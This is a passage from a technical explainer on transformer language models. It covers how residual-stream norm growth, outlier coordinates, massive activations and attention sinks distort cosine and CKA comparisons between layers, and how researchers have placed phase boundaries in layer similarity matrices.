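Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame norm growth under Pre-LN for the small contribution of deep layers. A Pre-LN sublayer computes $h+F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$, whose derivative with respect to $h$ is the identity matrix plus a term from $F$ and the normalisation. That term is inversely proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the state's coordinates. As $\sigma$ grows with depth, the term shrinks and the derivative approaches the identity, a trend they observed in Llama 2 7B. They conclude that deep layers fail to learn meaningful transformations.

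The derivative does not fully support this conclusion. Doubling $h$ halves the extra term but leaves the update $F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ unchanged. A derivative near the identity means that moving the state by a fixed distance hardly changes the update, but moving it by 1% of its length changes the update as much as it did before the doubling. The derivative therefore depends on the length of the state as well as on what the layer does, and a layer whose derivative is close to the identity may still add a vector that determines the prediction.

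Sun and colleagues prove only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, although their abstract calls the growth exponential. In their lemma, each layer multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by $1+1/\sigma$, up to constants. Taken literally, this factor turns $\sigma^2$ into $\sigma^2+\sigma$, which raises $\sigma$ by about a half per layer, so the variance would grow with the square of the depth.

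The measured growth is nevertheless large. In a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the last layer reached about 175 within 10,000 training steps. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, a 2026 study of models with equal width but different depths, found that deeper models had higher variance in the last layer.

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of each normalisation in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$. It held the last-layer variance at about 25 in the small model. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71. They also report that deep layers changed the direction of the hidden state more with this scaling.

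It is less clear why deep layers should do so. A smaller input usually produces a smaller output, so the scaling directly shortens late updates. If the updates in the coin-toss network had length $1/\sqrt l$ instead of 1, the 31st would be 0.09 times as long as the state it joins, compared with 0.18 without scaling. Any increase in turning must therefore come from how training adjusts the weights, and training does not always produce one. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three diagnostics of how much a model uses its later layers and found LayerNorm Scaling no better than ordinary Pre-LN. The scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers, as would be expected if it shortens late updates.

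The threshold for calling states similar also matters. Sun and colleagues call nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B highly similar to their predecessors because the angular distance between their states is below 0.2. But 0.2 corresponds to 36 degrees, and an update orthogonal to the state would have to be 0.73 times as long as the state to rotate it that far.

The harm from a large residual stream norm probably does not grow in proportion to the norm. If norm growth were the main obstacle to using many layers, designs that restrain it should cope better with depth than Pre-LN does. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and found that Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and Post-LN failed to train from 192. The paper proposes a competing design and averages only two training runs per setting,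 but it reached the same conclusion when it tuned the learning rate separately for every method.

### The input to the next sublayer

In a Pre-LN model with RMSNorm and gains of 1, a sublayer receives the vector $n=\sqrt d\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, which always has length $\sqrt d$. For two states $h$ and $h'$ at an angle $\theta$, the squared distance between the normalised vectors is

$$\lVert n-n'\rVert^2=d+d-2d\cos\theta$$

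and therefore

$$\lVert n-n'\rVert=\sqrt d\,\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

The lengths of $h$ and $h'$ have dropped out. An orthogonal update of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees and moves the normalised vector by about 10% of its length. The same update turns a state of length 100 by 0.57 degrees and moves the normalised vector by about 1%. The cosine reflects this difference in how much the next sublayer's input changes, but the Euclidean shift is 1 in both cases.

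Unequal gains can change the angle between states. Suppose two states are (10, 1) and (10, −1), about 11 degrees apart. A sublayer with gains of 0.1 and 1 turns them into multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the gains are reversed, the angle falls to about 1 degree. The relevant angle is therefore between the gain-weighted states $g\odot h$ and $g\odot h'$, where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With LayerNorm, we also have to subtract each state's mean first.

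To compare hidden states from adjacent layers, we have to decide whose gains to use, because layer 11 applies its own gains to $h_{10}$ and layer 12 applies different ones to $h_{11}$. It makes sense to use layer 12's gains, $g$, for both states, which compares its normal input with what it would receive if we skipped layer 11. We can compute the angle between $g\odot h_{10}$ and $g\odot h_{11}$ from stored hidden states and the model's weights. Layer 12's attention and MLP have separate gains, so there is one angle for each sublayer. Each angle measures only how far the input moves, and the matrices that follow can amplify some directions and suppress others.

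### The direct contribution to the output

The output involves a different length. In a Pre-LN model with RMSNorm, let $w_k$ be the row of the unembedding for token $k$ and let $g$ be the gains of the final normalisation. The logit of token $k$ is

$$z_k=\frac{w_k\cdot(g\odot h_L)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_L)}=\frac{w_k\cdot(g\odot h_0)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_k\cdot(g\odot u_l)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_L)}$$

The same number divides every term, whichever layer it comes from, and the length of the state when each update was added does not appear in the expression. The direct effects of updates on the output are therefore comparable across layers when the raw updates are projected onto the gain-weighted unembedding.

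Suppose a model's hidden state has 10,000 coordinates and a final length of 100, so that its final RMS is 1. An early layer adds an update of length 1 when the state has length 10, and a late layer adds another update of length 1 when the state has length 100. Both updates point in the direction that favours "Paris" over "London", and the gain-weighted difference between the two unembedding rows has length 2. Each update then raises the logit of "Paris" relative to "London" by 2, which multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "London" by 7.4.

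| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the state | 10 | 100 |
| Euclidean shift | 1 | 1 |
| Relative update size | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Angle turned | 5.7° | 0.57° |
| 1 − cosine | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Direct effect on the logit difference | 2 | 2 |

The late layer contributes a tenth as much as the early one by relative update size, and about a hundredth as much by the gap between the cosine and 1. Both figures are wrong for the direct path to the output. Cosine and Euclidean shift rank layers differently mainly because the cosine depends on the length of the state at that depth. The input to the next sublayer also depends on that length, but the output depends on the length of the final state.

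A flat cosine curve can mislead in the same way. If every update is orthogonal to the state and a fifth as long, the cosine between neighbouring states is 0.981 at every depth. But the state grows by 2% per layer, and the updates grow with it. An update 60 layers later is therefore 3.2 times as long and can directly add 3.2 times as much to a logit.

The length of an update sets only an upper limit on its direct effect, since the update can lie in directions that the unembedding does not use. Splitting the logits into a sum of contributions also holds the final norm fixed, which is misleading for some long updates. Suppose the last layer adds an exact copy of the state it received. Half of every logit in the sum is then attributed to this layer, but skipping it would leave the prediction unchanged because normalisation cancels the doubling. The cosine of 1 between the states before and after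 the layer correctly indicates that the prediction does not change, while the large Euclidean shift wrongly suggests that it does. For short updates at nearly right angles to the final state, the sum agrees well with the effect of subtracting the update from that state.

Early updates also act indirectly by changing the inputs of later layers, where the state's current length again matters. The early update in the example makes up a tenth of the state just after it is added but only a hundredth by the end of the network. Its share of later sublayers' inputs falls as the stream grows, although those sublayers may already have used it to produce their own updates.

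### Designs that control the norm

Post-LN resets the state to a standard size after every sublayer. With gains of 1, all states have length $\sqrt d$, so the Euclidean shift between two layers carries the same information as the cosine. However, equal shifts at different layers no longer contribute equally to the output, because each normalisation shrinks what earlier layers added. If a sublayer's output is orthogonal to the state and half as long, normalisation divides the existing state by about 1.12. After 20 such sublayers, an early contribution is about a tenth of its original size.

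Late layers tend to contribute more to the final state of a Post-LN model. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. Neighbouring states were most alike in the early layers under Post-LN and in the late layers under Pre-LN.

Repeated rescaling also affects the gradients during training. *Transformers Get Stable* proves that under Post-LN these gradients grow or decay exponentially with the number of layers. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trace the decay to the plain residual connection. They replace it with a Highway-style connection, which weights the old state and the new output before adding them, and report reliable training with more than 1,000 layers. Any calculation of an early layer's contribution to such a model's output has to include those weights.

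Under Sandwich-LN, or Peri-LN, with gains of 1, every sublayer adds a vector of length $\sqrt d$ for every token. The Euclidean shift across a sublayer is therefore constant and contains no information about what the sublayer does. If the outputs are also orthogonal to one another, the model reproduces the coin-toss network, in which cosines rise with depth by construction. Learned gains can change this. Figliolia and Millidge note that training usually exempts them from weight decay, so late layers can amplify their outputs and make the norm grow faster again.

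Some designs keep the stream itself at a fixed length. The normalised Transformer (nGPT) holds every hidden state at length 1. Franke and colleagues give its rule as

$$h\leftarrow\mathrm{norm}\big(h+\alpha(f-h)\big)$$

where $f$ is the sublayer's output, also scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is a learned step size. If $f$ is orthogonal to $h$ and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the state turns by 6.3 degrees, and it would do so at any depth.

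The anGPT model saves time by replacing the exact normalisation of the state with multiplication by $1/\sqrt{1-2\alpha+2\alpha^2}$, which restores the length when $f$ and $h$ are orthogonal. This keeps the length approximately constant because the lengths of random vectors with many coordinates cluster tightly around their average. In models with 0.5 billion parameters, the norm of the layers' inputs rose with depth in an ordinary GPT, rose much less in anGPT and did not rise in nGPT.

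Figliolia and Millidge separate the state's direction from its length. They first tried multiplying each layer's output by the current length of the stream, so that a layer would turn long and short states equally. Training was highly unstable because the outputs resembled the inputs, so each layer in effect multiplied the stream by a factor above 1, and the factors compounded. Their final design, NAG (for "norm-agnostic"), removes the part of each output that is parallel to the state and rescales the rest to a length that the network controls. A layer whose rescaled output is $r$ times as long as the state turns it by $\arctan r$. The norm remains as a separate number that sets the temperature of the final softmax, which determines how concentrated the probabilities are on the top candidates.

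In experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger than those of NAG models. In a NAG model, the cosine between neighbouring states depends only on $r$, which the network sets directly. Before computing a layer, the model can estimate how far the layer would turn the state, as a share of the layer's maximum turn, and skip the layer if that share is small. Models that skipped about 20% to 25% of their layers matched a full-depth baseline trained with the same compute.

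### When length carries information

Pre-LN normalisation removes a state's length before each sublayer, but length can still affect the state's direction after the next addition. Suppose two tokens have the states (10, 0) and (100, 0), which have a cosine of 1, and attention adds (0, 1) to both. The new states, (10, 1) and (100, 1), are about 5 degrees apart, so the MLP receives different inputs. Two states with a cosine of 1 are therefore interchangeable for the next sublayer, but not for the rest of the network.

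*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which this matters. A single attention layer, with no MLP or residual connection, has to count the spaces in a text. With linear attention, which adds up the weighted tokens without dividing by the total weight, every space adds the same vector $C$ to a fixed vector $A$ that comes from an end marker, and letters can be given no effect. After $n$ spaces the result is $A+nC$, from which a linear readout can recover $n$ exactly.

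If the layer normalises this result, the length is lost. Without $A$, every count would give the same direction and the count would disappear. With $A$ at right angles to $C$, the count survives as an angle from $A$:

$$\theta_n=\arctan(\omega n),\qquad \omega=\frac{\lVert C\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

For $\omega=0.1$, each space moves the unnormalised vector the same distance, but the first space turns it by 5.7 degrees, the eleventh by 2.7 degrees and the 101st by 0.06 degrees.

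A readout that returns the count as a single number has to magnify these small differences, which takes larger parameters. For texts of up to $L$ tokens and a fixed number of coordinates, Shaffy and colleagues prove that the necessary parameter norms grow as $L^{3/2}$ when normalisation follows attention and has no learned gain. With softmax attention and no normalisation, they grow as $L$. A learned gain after normalisation reduces the growth to $L^{3/4}$, because the gain and the readout vector can each supply part of the magnification. These results concern which parameters exist in a very small network, and a trained language model may represent counts quite differently. But they show that vectors with a high cosine can still be distinguished. The normalised vectors for 100 and 101 spaces have a cosine of 0.9999995, and in exact arithmetic a classifier with one output vector per count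 can tell them apart.

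## How outlier coordinates and a shared mean inflate similarity

One large coordinate can make two otherwise unrelated states look almost parallel. Suppose two states have 768 coordinates. Both have the value 100 in one coordinate, and the other 767 are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product, while the others add up to something typically within about 28 of zero. Each state has a squared length of about 10,000 + 767, so

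$$\cos(h,h')\approx\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}767}\approx 0.93$$

Without the shared coordinate, the cosine is typically within 0.04 of zero.

A mean vector common to all states can have the same effect without any coordinate standing out. If each state is $m+e$, where $m$ is the common vector and $e$ is an independent random part of squared length $s^2$, the cosine between two states is about

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+s^2}$$

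A mean vector $m$ with 3.6 in every coordinate is about as long as a vector whose only nonzero coordinate is 100, so it also gives a cosine of 0.93. Deleting one coordinate hardly changes this cosine, but subtracting $m$ reduces it to about zero. Subtracting the mean also works in the first example, because a coordinate that equals 100 in every state is part of the mean.

Subtracting the mean does not remove the effect of a large coordinate whose value varies between states. Suppose the coordinate is 100 in half the states and −100 in the other half. Its mean is zero, so subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged. The average cosine over random pairs is also zero, which makes the states look well spread, but each pair has a cosine of about 0.93 if the two signs agree and about −0.93 if they differ.

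### Anisotropy

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words at each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. The average would be about 0 if the states were spread evenly over all directions. States that favour some directions are called anisotropic. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12. Ethayarajh concluded that the states lie in a narrow cone, and suggested that the cone results from combining words with their context.

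To correct for anisotropy, Ethayarajh used each layer's average as a baseline and subtracted it from that layer's scores. This removes the offset but leaves the scores compressed. In the example with one large coordinate, suppose two occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 0.8 over the 767 ordinary coordinates. The large coordinate raises the cosine to 0.986, and subtracting the baseline of 0.929 leaves only 0.057. Dividing 0.057 by one minus the baseline would recover 0.8.

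Ethayarajh reported that GPT-2's last layer was almost maximally context-specific, because different occurrences of a word had an adjusted similarity near zero. But the baseline was almost 1, so the adjusted similarity could not have been much above zero whatever the states contained.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the anisotropy to individual coordinates. The cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, so they could calculate each coordinate's share of the average cosine over 500,000 pairs of tokens in four models with 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97% of an average cosine of 0.885. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99% or more. The cone was therefore narrow almost entirely because of a few coordinates.

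These coordinates also largely determined which tokens counted as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. When they deleted three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained 23%.

Earlier researchers had compared cosines between words' hidden states with human ratings of the words' similarity. They found poor agreement in late layers, which suggested that those layers had lost the words' meanings. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the states by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Agreement improved in almost every layer, and late layers did about as well as middle ones, so a few coordinates had caused most of the apparent loss of meaning.

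Recent models still have this problem. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embedding spaces of six large models and found about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) found a strong shared mean in both an early and a late layer of a language model. The mean in the early layer became more pronounced between training steps 10,000 and 170,000. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) found high raw cosines between tokens in most layers of image transformers. It subtracts each image's mean state because the high baseline can hide differences between layers.

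### Massive activations and attention sinks

A coordinate can also be extremely large for just a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such values massive activations and loosely defines them as having a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

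Massive activations are distinct from coordinates that are large for many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten such coordinates in the same model, and none of them had massive activations. A coordinate that is large for many tokens can inflate the similarity between almost any two tokens, while a massive activation inflates it among the few tokens that have one, and between different layers' states for those tokens.

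Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values appear and disappear. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 writes them, and the MLP of layer 31 adds values of similar size and opposite sign. The layers between change the affected coordinates by amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller. For a token with massive activations, the writing MLP's output in an affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

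$$\lambda_k(s\cdot n)^2$$

where $n$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a large number. An input close to $s$ therefore produces huge values in all these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions, and most inputs produce none. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether this happens.

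The first token almost always triggers massive activations because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows, and this map turns its state towards $s$. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first.

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Because a few huge coordinates dominate their states, normalisation turns those states into nearly the same vector. Their keys are then nearly constant too, so an attention head can learn to attend to these tokens by default.

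However, attention sinks do not require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation methods. Sandwich-LN reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the measured rate of attention sinks stayed about the same (46.0% and 44.7%) and perplexity fell slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. So two models can predict text about equally well but differ greatly in the coordinates that dominate their geometry.

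### A flat block from one coordinate

A massive activation that an early layer writes and a late layer removes can produce a block in a layer similarity matrix. For example, every layer in a ten-layer network might replace 767 coordinates with new random numbers, while layer 3 also sets the one remaining coordinate to 100 and layer 9 sets it back to zero. Any two states after layers 3 to 8 then have a cosine of about 0.93, and every other pair has a cosine near zero. The matrix shows a sharply bounded block in the middle layers, although the states there have only one number in common.

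The effect is stronger with the values in Llama 2 7B. Suppose the first token's other 4,094 coordinates have a root mean square of 1. If the model replaced all of them between layers 3 and 30, the cosine between the two states would still be 0.9995. By Shao and colleagues' threshold of 0.95, every layer in this range would count as idle for this token.

*OrthoRank* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between a token's normalised states at different layers in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Once the first token had become a sink, the similarity between its states at any two later layers was close to 1. For other tokens, the similarity fell as the gap between layers widened.

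The flat block is accurate for the first token, whose input hardly changes from one middle layer to the next, but it doesn't show that these layers also barely change the other tokens. Average Euclidean shift can mislead in a similar way at the edges of the block. If layer 2 moves the first token by 2,968 and each of 99 other tokens by 10, the average shift is about 40, four times what it would be without the first token. Layer 2 then looks like the start of a new phase for the whole text.

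### The first token in averages

How much the first token inflates similarity depends on how we average. If we compute a cosine for each of 100 tokens and average the cosines, the first token has a weight of 1%. If we average the states first, it has far more influence because its state is much longer than the others. For example, suppose each text has 20 tokens, the first token has the two massive activations of Llama 2 7B, and the other states are independent with length 64. The first token then contributes a vector of length 148 to the mean state, while the other 19 together contribute one of length 14. As a result, the mean states of two unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.99.

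*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an instance of this error. Averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. The comparison was uninformative until the study excluded the first position.

Measures computed from a whole table of token states are just as sensitive. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied why middle layers appear to compress text into few directions. They used the entropy

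$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th singular direction. Let $c$ be the first token's squared length divided by the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. They proved that the largest share is at least $c/(c+1)$.

For example, suppose the first of 100 tokens has a hidden state of length 1,000 and the others have states of length 10. Then $c$ is about 101, and the largest share is at least 0.99. Even if all 100 states are at right angles to each other, the entropy is only 0.14 bits. Without the first token, it would be 6.6 bits, the highest possible for 99 states.

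Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy fell and attention sinks appeared at the layers where the first token's norm jumped. In Llama 3 8B, they prevented the jump by removing the first MLP's contribution to that token. The normalised entropy then stayed at about 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

The loss of the sinks is good evidence that massive activations sustain them in this model. The higher entropy is weaker evidence about compression, because the intervention shortens the state that dominates the calculation. The entropy of the other tokens alone would better measure whether the model compresses the text. Looking only for an unusually long first state can also miss the imbalance, as in Gemma 7B, where all states start out long and the imbalance appears when the other tokens' states shrink.

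CKA removes a vector shared by every row, but not one shared by only a few. If a table has one row per token, a huge first-token state that persists across layers can push CKA between those layers close to 1. Debiased CKA leaves out the similarity of each row to itself, which largely removes the effect of one such row. Debiasing doesn't help when the table combines many texts, because their first-token states are similar to one another.

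Researchers had already seen the same kind of error in networks without massive first tokens. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced large blocks of similar layers in CKA matrices to a small number of dominant inputs. The blocks appeared whether the comparison used dot products, cosines or Euclidean distances, so switching to a measure that ignores length, such as cosine, did not prevent the error. Removing the dominant inputs eliminated the blocks in all three cases.

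### What each remedy discards

The table shows the cosine between two unrelated states from the 768-coordinate example. In the last row, only the first token of each 100-token text has the large coordinate, and both states are from first tokens.

| Source of the similarity | Raw | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate is 100 in every state | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Every coordinate has a mean of 3.6 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
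| One coordinate is 100 or −100 | 0.93 or −0.93 | 0.93 or −0.93 | about 0 |
| One coordinate is 100 in first tokens only | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Centring subtracts the mean state over many tokens, usually for each layer separately. This removes any change that a layer makes to all tokens alike. A layer that added the same vector to every state would appear to do nothing, even if the model depended on that vector. Centring is therefore safer for comparing inputs at one layer than for estimating how much a layer changes the state.

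Standardising also handles coordinates with a large spread. This is why Timkey and van Schijndel found that it worked in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where centring alone did not. However, it gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as those that vary a lot, so it may amplify noise. It also hides changes in a coordinate's scale between layers. Its effect on massive activations depends on how common they are in the sample. The 0.11 in the table rises to 0.54 if one token in 1,000 has the large coordinate, rather than one in 100.

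In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed a stronger correction that subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions in which the states vary most. But those directions may contain the main distinctions between inputs, and someone has to choose how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing them made little difference in GPT-2's last layer, however many they removed.

Dropping the first token is the simplest way to deal with massive activations, and the least harmful if the question is about the rest of the text. It may not be enough, because full stops and line breaks can carry massive activations too. In a speech recognition model, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found sinks at positions 20 and 21 whose states closely matched the first token's. Finding and excluding all tokens with extreme coordinates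 is better. Doing so removes any information about how the model uses these tokens, which matters because later tokens attend to them heavily.

One can also compare states after applying normalisation and the next sublayer's gains, as in the previous section. If the gain on the coordinate of 100 is 0.05 and the others are 1, the coordinate shrinks to 5 relative to the rest and the cosine falls from 0.93 to 0.03. If all gains are equal, the cosine stays at 0.93. This method weights each coordinate by the model's own gains, which is an advantage. But it measures only the input to one sublayer, and a coordinate that this sublayer suppresses remains in the residual stream, where a later layer can use it.

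### When large coordinates matter

Some large coordinates are essential to the model, which is the case against removing them. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B (at most four values in a text) to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of typical values did no harm. But when they replaced the massive activations with their averages over many texts, perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they contain almost no information about the particular text.

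We can therefore ignore them when asking how a model distinguishes one text from another, but not when asking which layers matter. The layer 2 MLP writes a constant that the whole model depends on, and a comparison that leaves out the first token would miss it.

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers of their models and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had very little effect. This is compatible with the damage that Sun, Chen and colleagues saw, since the two teams studied different coordinates, models and depths. Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed a coordinate after normalisation, which leaves the other coordinates unchanged, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed massive activations before normalisation, which enlarges all the others. With the lengths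 assumed above for Llama 2 7B, the other coordinates would become about 46 times larger in the next sublayer's input. This rescaling may have caused some of the damage.

Outliers in the last layer can affect the prediction directly. A large value in one coordinate changes each token's logit in proportion to that token's unembedding weight for the coordinate. If the weights are the same for all tokens, softmax cancels the change, but if they are higher for common tokens, those tokens become more likely. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found this effect in many models. Most of the last layer's outlier coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, so a correction fitted at one layer may remove the wrong coordinates at another.

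Massive activations may also make models more robust. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the growth of massive activations during training closely tracked accuracy under adversarial changes to the token embeddings. They argue that large values move states away from the boundaries where the network's behaviour changes abruptly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with much smaller activations that still reached good perplexity, but perplexity on ordinary text does not measure this kind of robustness.

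## What layer similarity matrices show about phases of processing

A layer similarity matrix has one row and one column for each layer, and each entry is the average similarity of two layers' hidden states on the same inputs. Researchers plot it as a heat map and look for phases, which are runs of consecutive layers with similar geometry. Three recent studies of language models each arrived at three phases using a different measure, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the researchers placed the boundaries.

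### Reading a matrix

Entries on the diagonal compare a layer with itself and equal 1. Entries next to the diagonal compare neighbouring layers, and a curve of adjacent-layer cosine shows only these. If the states change steadily, the matrix has a bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance. If the states change little for several layers, jump, and then change little again, the matrix has bright square blocks along the diagonal, with a sharp edge at the jump.

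One large update is enough to produce blocks in a layer similarity matrix. Suppose a token's state has length 10, and six layers each add an update at right angles to everything already in the stream. The fourth update has length 10 and the others have length 1. The states after layers 1 to 3 then have cosines of at least 0.99 with one another, as do the states after layers 4 to 6, but the cosine between a state from the first group and one from the second is about 0.7. The edge between the blocks correctly marks layer 4 as the layer that changed the state most. The second block shows only that layers 5 and 6 added little to the state, which isn't evidence that they work together.

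A matrix may also hold much less information than it seems to. If all later updates are orthogonal to $h_l$, its dot product with a later state $h_m$ is just $\lVert h_l\rVert^2$, so

$$\cos(h_l,h_m)=\frac{\lVert h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_m\rVert}\qquad (l<m)$$

For a single token, the 496 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model would then contain no information beyond 32 lengths. A simple check is to fill a second matrix with the ratios of these lengths and compare the two matrices. We can learn how the directions of the updates are related only from the differences between them. The check matters in practice because *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) found updates nearly at right angles to the current state at every depth in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

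The first and last layers often look different from the rest. The embedding contains no information about the surrounding text, and the first layers' updates tend to be large relative to it. Near the end, the state has to be in a form that the unembedding can turn into token predictions. A distinct last layer can also have more mundane causes. Some models remove their massive activations there, which changes the cosine similarity abruptly. The Hugging Face Transformers library also returns the last state of GPT-2 and Llama-style models after the final normalisation, so the last column of a matrix may contain similarities between a normalised vector and raw ones.

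### Similarity that rises towards the diagonal

Jiang and colleagues trained the 12-layer image classifier DeiT-S from scratch on two datasets, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and ImageNet with 1,000, and computed the average cosine similarity for every pair of layers. In both matrices, similarity rose towards the diagonal, was close to zero for layers far apart, and was almost never negative. On CIFAR-10 the late layers formed a block of similarly high values, but on ImageNet there was only a band along the diagonal.

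Their geodesic assumption is supposed to explain the rise. In the proof, it means that each input's state moves along a straight line at constant speed:

$$h_l=\Big(1-\frac{l}{L}\Big)h_0+\frac{l}{L}h_L$$

A state that moves straight towards $h_L$ turns towards it at every step, so its cosine with the last state has to rise. But a straight path with equal steps also requires every layer to add the same vector, $(h_L-h_0)/L$, which is a much stronger claim than the rise and is easy to test. If the first and last states are perpendicular and equally long, the straight line gives cosines with the last state of 0.32, 0.71 and 0.95 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. The coin-toss network gives 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87. These curves would be hard to tell apart in real data, but the cosine between successive updates is 1 for the straight line and 0 for the coin-toss network.

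Aubry and colleagues' measurements of trained language models are much closer to 0. Pandey and colleagues found average angles of 15 to 48 degrees between successive updates in their three small models, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. These paths are far straighter, perhaps partly because the team averaged the states over tokens first, but they still aren't straight lines.

Jiang and colleagues also connect similarity with predictions that settle early. They apply the final classifier to every layer and record the layer from which the top prediction no longer changes. They call this a saturation event. On both image datasets, the states were more similar to the final state where more saturation events occurred in early layers. They also report saturation events in Llama 3.

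Under strong assumptions, the probability of the correct class provably rises whenever the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the last state rises. The proof assumes that neighbouring states are equally long, that all last states of a class coincide and line up with that class's vector in the classifier, and that the class vectors are spread out evenly. An image classifier trained for a long time may come close to this arrangement, but a language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens seems much less likely to do so.

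The result can fail without these assumptions. Suppose the classifier scores class A by the first coordinate of the state and class B by 0.9 times the sum of both coordinates, and the state passes through (0.8, −0.6) and (0.9, 0.3) before ending at (1, 0). Its cosine with the final state rises from 0.80 to 0.95 to 1, while the top-scoring class changes from A to B and back to A. A high similarity to the last layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction has settled.

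The depth at which predictions settle depends partly on the training objective. Jiang and colleagues trained a second 12-layer DeiT-S with a penalty for wrong predictions at every layer, using one shared classifier and giving later layers more weight. On CIFAR-10, this model needed only about 7 layers to reach the accuracy that the ordinary model reached at layer 12. Its states also resembled the final state at earlier layers. When they instead trained directly for high cosine similarity, both the similarity and the accuracy of early layers improved only slightly. An ordinary model's similarity matrix therefore doesn't show how many layers its task needs.

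The last experiment compared two networks of nine fully connected layers that classified handwritten digits. With residual connections, CKA, cosine similarity and the accuracy of the final classifier all rose together. Without them, CKA with the last layer no longer followed accuracy, but cosine similarity still did. This is probably because layers without a residual connection can rotate the states freely, which doesn't change CKA but does affect the final classifier.

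### How three studies placed their boundaries

Pandey and colleagues report a cosine similarity between neighbouring states of 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase (in GPT-2), 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third. They put the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth and describe no procedure for finding them. They say the boundaries are consistent across their three models, but this would be true of any set of models if the boundaries were defined as fixed fractions of the depth.

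Some of their other results don't fit these boundaries well. They say that most semantic computation takes place in the middle phase. But when they measured how closely words from one category, such as animals, cluster together compared with other words, the clustering peaked in layers 17 to 19 of TinyLlama's 22 and in layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5's 28. These layers are in the last phase, "output preparation", which they say starts after layer 16 in TinyLlama and layer 21 in Qwen2.5.

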